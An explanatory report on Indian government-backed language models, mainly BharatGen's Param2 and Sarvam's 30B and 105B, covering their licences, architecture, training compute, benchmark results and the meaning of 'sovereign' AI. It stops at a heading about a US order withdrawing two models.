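Anyone can download Param2, but only for non-commercial use. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), its page on AIKosh, lists the licence as Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, so a company that wanted to sell a product based on Param2 would need separate permission. But the launch statement said that developers and enterprises could "immediately begin building, fine-tuning, and deploying" products with BharatGen's models, according to Digital Terminal's *BharatGen Launches 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model*. The non-commercial restriction is strange for a model that taxpayers have funded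 in full and that DST described as a public good.

In June 2026 the American site Hugging Face showed 37,600 downloads of Param2, a count that normally covers the past month. Several months later, AIKosh, the Mission's own website, showed 94. Developers evidently prefer Hugging Face, although its count includes automated downloads and does not show how many people use the model.

BharatGen has few applications in regular use so far. In February, Bal described its work as "at the pilot stage". Its MahaGPT project answers questions about the Maharashtra government's administrative orders in Marathi and English. Another project, DocBodh, explains legal notices, bank statements and official forms. The consortium also built an assistant that assesses students' spoken English without marking them down for a regional accent.

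It is unclear how good Param2 is. Bal told Anzar and Shivam that it was in the same range as other models with 17 to 20 billion parameters, and that BharatGen would publish benchmark results. The AIKosh page lists specifications but no scores. BharatGen's description of the model includes a few sample answers, among them a correct solution to a school problem about average marks, but a developer can always find a few good answers to show. The same description calls Param2 an "early post-training checkpoint", meaning a version saved before BharatGen had finished refining the model.

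BharatGen has put more visible effort into writing tests. It has published sets of 15,000 to 24,000 questions on Indian law, finance, farming and Ayurveda, and another set on less common Indian languages. Bal said the team once made an existing test harder even though this moved its own model from first place to second. The published sets would be most useful if outside researchers ran Param2 and its foreign rivals on them under the same conditions.

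### The plan for a trillion parameters

The Mission's award is meant to help BharatGen build a model with up to a trillion parameters. Upadhyay describes the planned system as a "mother model" for many fields. BharatGen could adapt it for law, farming or medicine, as it did on a much smaller scale with Param-1.

No model close to that size has appeared. In autumn 2026 the largest text model on BharatGen's AIKosh page was still Param2, and the newer entries included a 5-billion-parameter version of Param-1 and updated speech models.

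Param2's figures give a rough idea of what the larger model would need. If BharatGen kept the same proportion of active parameters and amount of text, training would take 59 times as much computing, or about 17 million GPU-hours, which is nearly as much as Sarvam's whole grant. It would take almost four years on Param2's 512 chips, or about six months on 4,096, and would cost about ₹217 crore at the Mission's current six-month rate for an H100.

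The estimate could be well off in either direction. Developers usually make a smaller share of a very large model active, which would lower the cost, but big clusters waste more time on faults and communication, which would raise it. Still, the award would pay for such a run four times over, so money for computing should not stop BharatGen. It would also need thousands of linked GPUs in one place and, if the model is to be more Indian than Param2, much more text in Indian languages.

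BharatGen has also joined Project Tapestry, in which partners from seven countries plan to build large models together. Each partner would keep control of its own data and computers and could train its own version of the shared model. If the project works, BharatGen may not have to train its largest model alone.

### Gnani's voice models and Avataar's video model

Most voice assistants use one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply, and a third to read the reply aloud. Each step adds a delay, and the first step loses the speaker's tone. Gnani's Inya VoiceOS, which has 5 billion parameters, takes in speech and produces speech directly.

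At the summit, Gnani's co-founder Ananth Nagaraj told Outlook Business that the model supported six languages. Jain and Thakur give more than 15, but Nagaraj is the better source for his own product. He planned a 14-billion-parameter version with 12 languages, followed by one with 70 billion parameters within a year. Gnani also launched Vachana, a speech-to-text model for businesses, trained on more than a million hours of recordings.

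Later in 2026 Gnani published a text model with 30 billion parameters, about 3.5 billion of them active. According to its model card, *gnani-evon-v3.3*, it beat Sarvam's 30B model in all 11 languages of MILU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the much larger Sarvam 105B in 10. It also came within a quarter of a point of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano on understanding Indian languages. The model uses Nvidia's Nemotron design, so its scores alone do not show how much of the work was Gnani's. It is separate from the 14-billion-parameter voice model that the Mission chose Gnani to build.

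Avataar's proposal to the Mission was for talking avatars that could advise farmers or patients in their own languages. Its video model, Varya, could produce the avatars' moving images, but they would also need a language model to generate the advice and a voice to speak it.

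## Sarvam 30B and 105B: how they were built and how well they perform

Sarvam AI launched language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi summit and published the weights of both in March 2026. By the company's measurements, the larger model is roughly as good as American and Chinese open models of its size. An independent test in April ranked it below all four similar models in the comparison. Pre-training the two models probably took about 5% of the GPU time that the Mission granted Sarvam.

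### From launch to release

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in July 2023, after working at AI4Bharat, a research initiative for Indian-language AI. Kumar presented the two models on 18 February 2026. According to IANS's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models*, he said the 105B beat DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model about six times its size, on several benchmarks. He also said it was cheaper than Google's Gemini Flash and better on many tests.

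Sarvam released the weights on 6 March, according to *Sarvam 30B (High)*, a page from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. Anyone can download them from AIKosh or Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, as CIOL reported in *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India*. Unlike BharatGen's licence for Param2, Apache 2.0 lets companies sell products based on the models.

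Some of the specifications changed between the launch and the release:

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Active parameters, as announced in February | 1 billion | 9 billion |
| Active parameters, as published in March | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Context, as announced in February | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Context after release | 65,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
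| Layers | 19 | 32 |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 6 of 128, plus 1 shared | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared |
| Training text | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Sarvam product that uses it | Samvaad, for automated calls and chats | Indus, a chat assistant |

The early figures came from Sarvam itself. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* quotes a company post that gives 9 billion active parameters for the 105B.

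### How the models work

Each model is a stack of layers. In every layer, a token goes through an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through one or more sub-networks. The first layer has a single large sub-network, and each of the others has 128 experts and a router, like those in Param2.

Sarvam's router uses a sigmoid function to give each of the 128 experts its own score between 0 and 1. In the older softmax method, the scores have to add up to one, so raising one expert's score lowers the others.

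The router also adds a small correction, called a bias, to each expert's score. In the usual version of this method, the training program raises the bias of experts that have received too few tokens and lowers it for those that have received too many. Without some correction, an expert that does slightly better early in training gets more tokens, improves by training on them and gets still more, until a few experts process most of the tokens.

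Readers can check the active-parameter figures using the dimensions on Sarvam AI's model card. Each expert in the 105B consists of three grids of 4,096 × 2,048 numbers, or about 25 million parameters. The 128 experts in each of 31 layers hold about 100 billion of the model's 106 billion parameters. In each of these layers, a token uses eight of those experts plus the shared expert, for a total of 7.0 billion active parameters across the layers. The attention steps and the first layer account for the other 3.3 billion. Assuming the 30B's layers are equally wide, the same calculation gives 1.6 billion active parameters for its experts alone, so the 1 billion announced at the launch was too low.

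The two models differ most in their attention mechanisms. For each earlier token, a model stores a key, which it uses to calculate how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. In ordinary attention, dozens of "heads" capture different relationships in the text, and each stores its own keys and values. This store grows with every token and takes up memory for every user the computer serves.

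The 30B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, so it stores only four sets per layer. The 105B uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers. NVIDIA, whose engineers worked on the models, compares this part of the design to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1.

If the compressed list has 576 numbers per token in each layer, as in DeepSeek's design and as the model card suggests, a full 128,000-token context takes up about 4.8 gigabytes of memory. Without compression, storing separate keys and values for 64 heads would take up about 172 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold.

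### How Sarvam trained them

Sarvam trained both models from scratch in India on the Mission's GPUs, according to *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company's main technical account. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had three phases: a long main run, a shorter "mid-training" phase, and a final phase that extended the context, the amount of text the models can process at once. The training text included code, web pages, mathematics, specialist knowledge and several languages. Some of it was synthetic, meaning written by other models.

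Sarvam says a "substantial portion" of the training budget went to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but it gives no percentage to compare with Param2's 16%.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, Sarvam trained the models on prompts paired with good answers. It took many of the prompts from public collections but found most of those repetitive and too easy, so it generated harder ones. The training data also included records of models using tools and working on real software, and safe answers to harmful requests, some specific to India.

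The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For some problems, a program can check the answer, for example by testing whether code runs correctly. For others, Sarvam scored the attempts against a list of criteria.

Sarvam's method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. Eight attempts at a problem that the model solves half the time will almost always include both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem only 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail two times in three. With 32 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to one in five.

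Sarvam therefore divided its attempts unevenly among the problems. It first removed those that were far too easy or far too hard. For each remaining problem, it used the model's current success rate to estimate how much the model would learn from further attempts. It then allocated a fixed total of attempts to the problems where it expected the most benefit. This is a sensible use of expensive GPU time, but Sarvam did not compare it with an even division, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped.

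Sarvam says it developed every stage in-house, including the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA says its engineers "helped Sarvam AI build" the models and that Sarvam used NVIDIA's NeMo and Megatron-LM software, including NeMo-RL for reinforcement learning. Sarvam's acknowledgements credit NVIDIA with libraries for every major stage, so Sarvam most likely built its own data and training methods on top of NVIDIA's software. Whether this makes the models less "indigenous" depends on how the term is defined.

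### Making the models cheap to run

A tokenizer designed for Indian scripts lowers the cost of every answer by using fewer tokens per word. ICAI's *Sarvam-1* reports that the tokenizer of Sarvam's earlier model used 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word of Indian-language text.

A million 100-word answers in Tamil, at 2.1 tokens per word, would use 210 million tokens and cost ₹5,250 at Sarvam's November 2026 price of ₹25 per million output tokens. At the 11.89 tokens per word that BharatGen measured for Meta's Llama, the same answers would cost ₹29,725 at the same price, and each would take nearly six times as long to write. The saving is smaller against tokenizers that handle Indian scripts better. With NVIDIA's Nemotron-Mini, which uses 3.57 tokens per Tamil word, the answers would cost ₹8,925.

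Sarvam designed a newer tokenizer for the 30B and 105B that covers the same 22 Indian languages as Param2, in 12 scripts. The company reports that the 30B produces three to six times as many tokens per second on one H100 as a comparable Qwen3 model from China's Alibaba. For text in Indian languages, the tokenizer raises this advantage to as much as ten times.

Part of that speed came from work with NVIDIA. The 30B answers phone calls, so the two companies wanted at least 95% of replies to begin within a second. Choosing the experts took 560 of the 3,432 microseconds that each layer needed to process a batch of prompts. Merging several small steps into one cut this to 134, and with similar changes elsewhere, the total fell to 2,575, a quarter less. Using one H100 to process prompts and another to generate replies increased speed further. NVIDIA sells the chips and later invested in Sarvam,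 so it had an interest in reporting good results, but the measurements are detailed enough for other engineers to test.

### How much computing the training needed

The formula used earlier for Param2, six calculations per active parameter for each token, gives these totals:

105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³

30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³

The 105B therefore needed about three times as much computing as the 30B, even though Sarvam trained it on less text.

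If each H100 ran at 30% of its rated speed, as in Param2's training run, training the 105B model took about 690,000 GPU-hours and the 30B about 210,000. The total of 900,000 is 5% of the 17.7 million GPU-hours in Sarvam's grant. All 4,096 GPUs could have done the work in just over nine days.

Even if the chips ran at only 15% of their rated speed, pre-training the two models would use just a tenth of the grant. It would use the whole grant only if they ran at 1.5%. DeepSeek reported training the 671-billion-parameter V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than a sixth of what Sarvam received.

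Several other uses could account for the difference:

- The formula leaves out the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. With the 262,000 tokens that the model directory ApX lists for the 105B, this would add about 170,000 GPU-hours for the two models.
- Sarvam also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, according to NVIDIA. On 16 trillion tokens, that would take about 270,000 GPU-hours. It had speech models to build as well.
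- Writing a trillion tokens of synthetic text would take about 280,000 GPU-hours at 1,000 tokens per second per chip.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes a huge number of long answers one token at a time, which uses the chips much less efficiently than pre-training.
- Sarvam tested several mixtures of training text before choosing one, and large projects usually include failed runs.
- The 17.7 million hours include any time when the chips were idle.

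The first three items and the two pre-training runs come to about 1.6 million GPU-hours, or 9% of the grant. Reinforcement learning, experiments and idle time would have to account for nearly all of the other 16 million. A young company could easily waste a lot of time on its first large training project, but only Sarvam's usage records could show how the hours were used.

The grant may also have lasted longer than its delivery dates suggest. According to *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026), Sarvam said in November 2026 that its subsidised access had ended in March, not January. Either the six months started late or the government extended them, which would make the gap even larger. Kumar also described the subsidy as a 40% discount, which suggests the government did not pay the whole bill.

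### Sarvam's own results

Sarvam compared the 105B with three open models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The scores below come from Sarvam's technical account and model card, and higher is better.

| Test | What it covers | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
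| MMLU Pro | Harder knowledge questions | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Beyond AIME | Harder mathematics | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 84.8 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
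| Arena Hard v2 | Open-ended requests | 71.0 | 68.1 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| Writing Bench | Writing | 80.5 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.46 or 60.9 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

The technical account covers 14 tests, with the 105B first on five and gpt-oss-120B first on six. Sarvam's claim that its model "matches or outperforms most" others in its class is fair on these figures, although most of the differences are only a few points. The 105B's clearest strengths are web research and customer service, and its main weaknesses are repairing software and handling open-ended requests.

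Two of the rows need caution. Sarvam gives Qwen3-Next's SWE-bench score as 34.46 in the technical account but 60.9 on the model card. One may be Sarvam's own measurement and the other Alibaba's, but Sarvam attributes both to the same test setup. The 105B ranks third of the four models if the lower score is right and last if the higher one is. It came last on Writing Bench, which appears on the model card but not in the technical account.

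The 30B's results have a similar problem. Its AIME score is 80.0 in the technical account's table but 88.3 in the text below it and on Sarvam AI's model card. The 105B's score is also 88.3, and both models are listed at 96.7 with tools. The two models may have done equally well, or someone may have copied the 105B's results into the 30B's by mistake.

The figures support Kumar's launch claim about R1. The 105B beat the May 2025 version of R1 on five of nine tests, including mathematics and web research, and lost on science, knowledge and both programming tests. But R1 was an old model by then. Sarvam acknowledges that it compared the 105B with an earlier generation of large models and that newer ones were built with much more computing power.

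Sarvam also tested the models on problems published after June 2025, when their training data ends, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. On a January 2026 paper of JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, the 105B answered 70 of 75 questions correctly at the first attempt. The model cannot process images, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro described the diagrams. In a February programming contest for less experienced competitors, the 105B solved six of eight problems at the first attempt and the 30B solved four.

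### What Artificial Analysis found

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis ran both models through its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives these scores:

| Models of about 100B | Score | Models of about 30B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
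| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

The leading model at the time reportedly scored 57. Both new models clearly improved on Sarvam's previous model, which scored 8 and was adapted from Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion active parameters, half as many as the 105B, so it is cheaper to run, and it also scores higher on the index. Artificial Analysis was therefore wrong to say that all four of the 105B's rivals use more active parameters.

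GLM-4.5-Air's result is the hardest to reconcile with Sarvam's account. The 105B beat that model on 13 of the 14 tests in the technical account but trails it by five points on the index. The choice of tests probably explains much of the discrepancy. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the January 2026 version of the index dropped several tests that the best models had nearly mastered and replaced them with harder ones based on real work. The dropped tests were MMLU Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, and Sarvam reports good scores on all three.

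The 105B did very badly on two of the remaining or new tests. On Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model must complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 1.5%, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. If all ten tests in the index counted equally, this gap would account for about two of the five points. The 30B scored 2.3%, so the larger model's greater knowledge did not help. Both models may have had trouble using an unfamiliar set of tools.

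AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives no penalty for declining to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, the 105B scored −60 and the 30B scored −72. A model that answered every question and got 20% right would also score −60. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the 105B scored 90.6, do not penalize wrong guesses, so the same model can look well informed on MMLU and unreliable on AA-Omniscience.

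Both sets of results show that the 105B is relatively good at tasks that need many steps and tools. Artificial Analysis gave it 25 on these tasks, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21, and Sarvam's own table shows the same strength on τ²-Bench. Sarvam's table also shows a weakness in repairing software. The 105B is therefore better suited to a company that wants a customer-service agent than its score of 18 suggests. It is worse than Sarvam's table suggests at programming and at answering factual questions without a web search.

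Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in its index again. Its November 2026 page, *Sarvam*, gives no score for the 105B on version 5.0.1. ApX lists a later score of 0.09, presumably 9 out of 100, without naming the version. If that figure is right, the drop from 18 more likely reflects a harder index than a worse model.

### The Indian-language test

Sarvam's best-known result is that the 105B wins 90% of comparisons in Indian languages, on a test the company designed itself. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general conversation and 20 each for science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. It then translated them into 22 Indian languages and presented each translation in both the language's own script and the Latin letters that many Indians use when texting. This produced 4,840 prompts.

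For each prompt, Google's Gemini 3 compared answers from two models and chose the better one on four criteria: fluency, correct language and script, usefulness, and length. To help Gemini judge usefulness, Sarvam gave it English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 105B won 90% of comparisons on average and 84% on the technical subjects. The 30B won 89% on average and 87% on the technical subjects.

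The test includes Latin-letter prompts, which reflect how people write and which most tests leave out. Sarvam also published the questions and judging instructions, so anyone can repeat the test. Even counting only the 110 original prompts, the margin of error on 90% is about six points, so the lead is too large to be luck.

The 90% figure is an average over the four criteria, and only usefulness covers whether an answer is correct, so the model may not give better answers nine times out of ten. A model that won every comparison on fluency, script and length but only 60% on usefulness would also average 90%. A foreign model could lose on script while giving the better answer if it replied in Hindi script to a Hindi question written in Latin letters.

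Another weakness is that the prompts were originally in English. They can show whether a model writes good Marathi, but not whether it understands a question that only a Marathi speaker would ask, such as one about a local land record. The average also gives Santali the same weight as Hindi, which has many times more speakers. In its documentation, Sarvam promises support for only ten Indian languages and English.

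Gemini may also be a poor judge of the smaller languages. Sarvam does not report checking Gemini's judgments against those of human speakers. AI judges often agree with people about which of two English answers is better, but Gemini was trained on far less Bodo or Santali than English, and mistakes it cannot detect do not count against a model.

Sarvam's result is less flattering on MILU, the test on which Gnani reported outscoring both Sarvam models in nearly every language. AI4Bharat created MILU with set answers, so it needs no AI judge. The 30B's model card lists a score of 76.8, ahead of six rivals but behind Alibaba's Qwen3-30B at 82.6. The technical account omits this result and describes both models as state of the art on Indian-language benchmarks.

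Sarvam and Gnani ran these MILU tests themselves, and the Artificial Analysis index does not measure Indian-language ability. The central claim that these models serve Indian users better than foreign models do therefore still rests on tests by companies with a commercial interest in the results. A trial in which speakers of Indian languages compared answers to their own questions, without knowing which model wrote each one, would be much better evidence.

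### Newer models

In July, Sarvam announced a platform for organisations that want to adapt models for their own use, with new 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). If these models use all their parameters for every token, training them took about 860,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. Any training done before March 2026 could have used the Mission's GPUs.

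The same month, Sarvam announced plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and price it at a fifth of what foreign rivals charge (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). In August, NVIDIA joined a $75 million investment round in Sarvam. Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* describes this as NVIDIA's first strategic investment in an Indian company.

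Prism followed on 4 November. It is a version of the 105B that makes quick decisions within business software and responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. Companies can download it and run it on their own computers.

The most important update was Sarvam-105B-1711, which the company released with open weights on 22 November. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the model averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3. Both rivals are inexpensive models and not their makers' strongest. The results come from Sarvam's internal tests, according to the model card.

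The February version had averaged 42.6 on the same tests, according to the Taiwanese news report *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). On Sarvam's new measure of Indian-language ability, the model that won 90% of comparisons in March scored 30.1, while the new version scored 79.1. The 90% and the 30.1 are on different scales, but an improvement that large means the March comparisons missed a lot of mistakes.

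The new version has the same total and active parameter counts as the old one, and Sarvam still reports 12 trillion tokens of pre-training. The company probably kept the original pre-trained model and improved the later training stages. In that case, the February model's later training didn't make full use of its pre-training, which would also help explain its poor results in Artificial Analysis's tests.

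The update can also run on less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the 105B takes up about 212 gigabytes, so it needs at least three H100s. Sarvam has published a compressed 65-gigabyte version that fits on one NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

Sarvam claims that the new model costs less than a fifth as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Kanchwala quotes a post that gives the price of ₹25 per million output tokens as $0.15, but ₹25 is about $0.27. The $0.15 is a blended price of ₹13.75 per million tokens, based on three input tokens, at ₹10 per million, for every output token. The post gives Google's price as $0.85, so the claim holds if that is also a blended price. The claim may not hold for long, because Sarvam AI's developer documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, describes the rates as introductory and guarantees them only until the end of 2026.

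Sarvam's paid service now runs the November weights, but its documentation page still gives the March benchmark scores for the earlier model, including the 90% win rate. The page also lists a context of 128,000 tokens, while 葉 reports 160,000.

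## What "indigenous" and "sovereign" require

An indigenous model is one made by people in India. A sovereign model is one that India can keep running no matter who objects. A model can be one without being the other, though Indian officials and companies often use the words interchangeably. Sarvam's 2026 models are mostly indigenous, and India can keep running them, but only on imported chips. In June 2026, a US government order cut Indian users off from the American company Anthropic's two most advanced models, which no Indian model was good enough to replace. One was unavailable for nearly three weeks and the other for longer.

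### How officials and developers use the words

MeitY's call for proposals came close to setting a test for "indigenous" by requiring developers to train their models on Indian datasets. But it set no minimum share of Indian data, and half of the training text for BharatGen's Param2 is English.

The government has used "sovereign" to claim much more. PIB says Sarvam has a "full-stack sovereign AI ecosystem", "developed end-to-end within the country", that includes computing infrastructure. The stack is everything an AI service depends on, from chips up to applications. Sarvam AI's website combines the two ideas, offering AI "with full control, developed and operated entirely in India". BharatGen's stated aim is closer to the ordinary meaning of sovereignty. According to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026), its Param2 model is meant to "reduce India's dependence on foreign AI systems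 and strengthen domestic technological control".

Sarvam set itself a stricter standard when it launched its chat assistant, Indus, defining true sovereignty in AI as building "the full stack of technology from the ground up" in a post quoted by Northeast Herald. No Indian model meets it, as Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan in effect told Business Today. He listed six layers: energy, chips, the efficient running of imported systems, models, platforms and applications. Sarvam works on the models. On chips, he said, "We are not in that race today. We will have to import." PIB's claim about computing infrastructure is therefore true only in the sense that the data centres are in India.

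A definition that nothing can meet is not much use. It is more practical to ask who could stop a particular service, how quickly, and what would still work the next day. On that test, all four combinations of the two words are possible:

| | India can keep it running | A foreign company or government can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Made in India** | Sarvam 105B on an Indian company's servers | An Indian model that runs only on a foreign company's cloud |
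| **Made abroad** | A Chinese open-weights model on an Indian company's servers | Anthropic's Claude |

### What a foreign government or company could withdraw

| Layer | What India controls | What it does not control | What others could withdraw, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Machines that Indian companies have installed | Design and manufacture | New deliveries, within days; installed chips keep working |
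| Training software | Downloaded copies and Sarvam's own additions | NVIDIA's drivers and future versions | Updates and support, at once; existing copies keep working |
| Data | Text that Indian teams have collected or written | New foreign text, code and models that write synthetic data | Future material only |
| Methods | What Indian teams have learned | Research at foreign laboratories | Future publications only |
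| Weights | Sarvam's and BharatGen's models, and copies of foreign open ones | Closed models such as Claude | Closed models, within hours; downloaded weights, never |
| Hosting | Yotta's, E2E's and other Indian data centres | American companies' clouds, even in India | Accounts, within hours |
| Ownership | The shares of Indian founders and investors | The shares of American investors | Future funding, over months |
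| Skilled staff | Teams working in India | Where those people choose to work; NVIDIA's engineers | NVIDIA's help, at once; staff, over months |

**Chips** are the greatest weakness. Almost two-thirds of the Mission's pool consists of three Nvidia models, and every other type in the published lists comes from AMD, Intel, Google or Amazon, which are also American companies. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. Buying fewer chips from Nvidia and more from AMD would give India some bargaining power over prices but would not reduce its exposure to US export rules.

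Those rules have already come close to limiting India. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a regulation that would have restricted most countries, including India, to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each through 2027, with exceptions for some large buyers. Yotta alone now plans to order nearly twice that many. The Trump administration dropped the regulation in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

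Chips already in India would keep working under a ban on sales. Sarvam could still serve its 105B model, which needs only one workstation card when compressed. It could also train others of the same size, since pre-training both of its 2026 models probably took the equivalent of nine days on 4,096 H100s. The ban would hurt future projects, such as the 10,000 GPUs in MeitY's October bidding round and the trillion-parameter models that Sarvam and BharatGen are planning.

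The Mission may lose access to its Google and Amazon chips more easily than to its Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon mainly rent out their own chips from data centres they run themselves, and they can cut off access to a chip rented this way as quickly as they can close a cloud account. If Zenteiq, which is building its engineering model for Google's TPUs, lost access to them, it would have to rewrite much of its software for another chip.

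**Training software** is a relatively small worry because NVIDIA has published the code of its main training tools, NeMo and Megatron-LM, so Sarvam can keep using and changing the versions it has. The drivers that let programs use the chips are not open, but installed copies would keep working. NVIDIA says that "generic distributed training frameworks couldn't keep up" with models as large as Sarvam's. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it suggests that Sarvam would have lost time without NVIDIA's tools.

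Help from NVIDIA's engineers would be harder to replace. Raghavan said that running imported systems efficiently is one of India's gaps, and NVIDIA contributed most in that area, by rewriting parts of Sarvam's software so that it answered faster.

Hosting a model in India does not by itself give India control over it. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that Anthropic serves Claude from Amazon's Indian data centres, so an Indian bank can use it without sending data abroad. But Anthropic still decides which models to offer there, and it has to obey US orders.

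Microsoft had already cut off an Indian company, the oil refiner Nayara Energy, from its cloud, email and Teams services in July 2025, a year before the Anthropic order (Business Today, 2026). The European Union had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is partly Russian-owned. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Government systems may be exposed in the same way. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, a piece of investment research, lists DigiLocker, where Indians store official documents, among the public services that run on Amazon's cloud.

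**Ownership** gives foreign investors influence over what Sarvam builds next, but does not let them switch off what it has already built. HCLTech, an Indian IT company, bought 10.46% of Sarvam for $150 million in June 2026, Business Standard (2026) reported. The American firms Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and NVIDIA are also shareholders. BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* points out that governments see sovereignty as "a question of control" while investors see it as one of returns, and the two do not always align. For example, a trillion-parameter model may be good for India's independence but a poor investment.

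**Skilled staff** may be the easiest thing to lose. According to Business Today, 30 to 40 people at Sarvam work on models, and the core language-model group has about 15. A foreign laboratory could hire half that group within a few months without any government order. Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru, Sarvam's home city.

### Adapting a foreign model or starting from scratch

Sarvam's main language model of 2025, Sarvam-M, was adapted from the French model Mistral Small. The Mission had chosen Sarvam for a different kind of work, and in May 2025 Sarvam AI (2025) publicly distinguished the "final foundational models trained from scratch" from a series of earlier releases that would show its work on the later stages of training.

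Most of Sarvam-M's knowledge came from Mistral's training, so it was indigenous only in its added skill with Indian languages and reasoning. But it was no easier to take away than the 105B model, because Mistral had published Sarvam-M's base model, Mistral Small, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence's terms are "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and nobody can delete copies that others have downloaded.

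Training from scratch mainly gives a country the ability to make the next model. The team that built the 105B chose its own tokenizer, size and training text, whereas a team that adapts Mistral Small has to accept Mistral's choices and wait for Mistral to publish a better model. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other founder, told Business Today that the company measures its progress by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive language model it can develop in-house. That is a good measure of "indigenous" because it allows for degrees, but Sarvam has never published a figure for it.

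The 2026 models are not entirely Indian work. NVIDIA says its engineers helped build them, and the 105B model's attention mechanism resembles DeepSeek's. AI developers everywhere borrow published methods, and DeepSeek's own researchers built on American work. NVIDIA's direct help matters more, because Sarvam may not be able to do that part of the work alone. Since an Indian company chose the data and trained the models in India, it is fair to call the models indigenous, but not the whole stack.

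Sarvam's publicity has long blurred that distinction. TelecomTalk's *Sarvam AI Launches Sarvam-1, New Language Model Optimised for Indian Languages* reports an announcement in which Kumar called Sarvam-1, an earlier model, the first one "trained from scratch with data, research, and compute being fully in India". In the same announcement, an NVIDIA vice-president said Sarvam had developed it on "Nvidia's full-stack AI platform".

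Publishing the weights of the 105B guaranteed that Indians can use the model, but it also limited India's control, because neither Sarvam nor the Indian government can stop others from using it. The American cloud company Vultr, for example, gives instructions for running the model on its own servers.

### How the US government withdrew two models in June 2026

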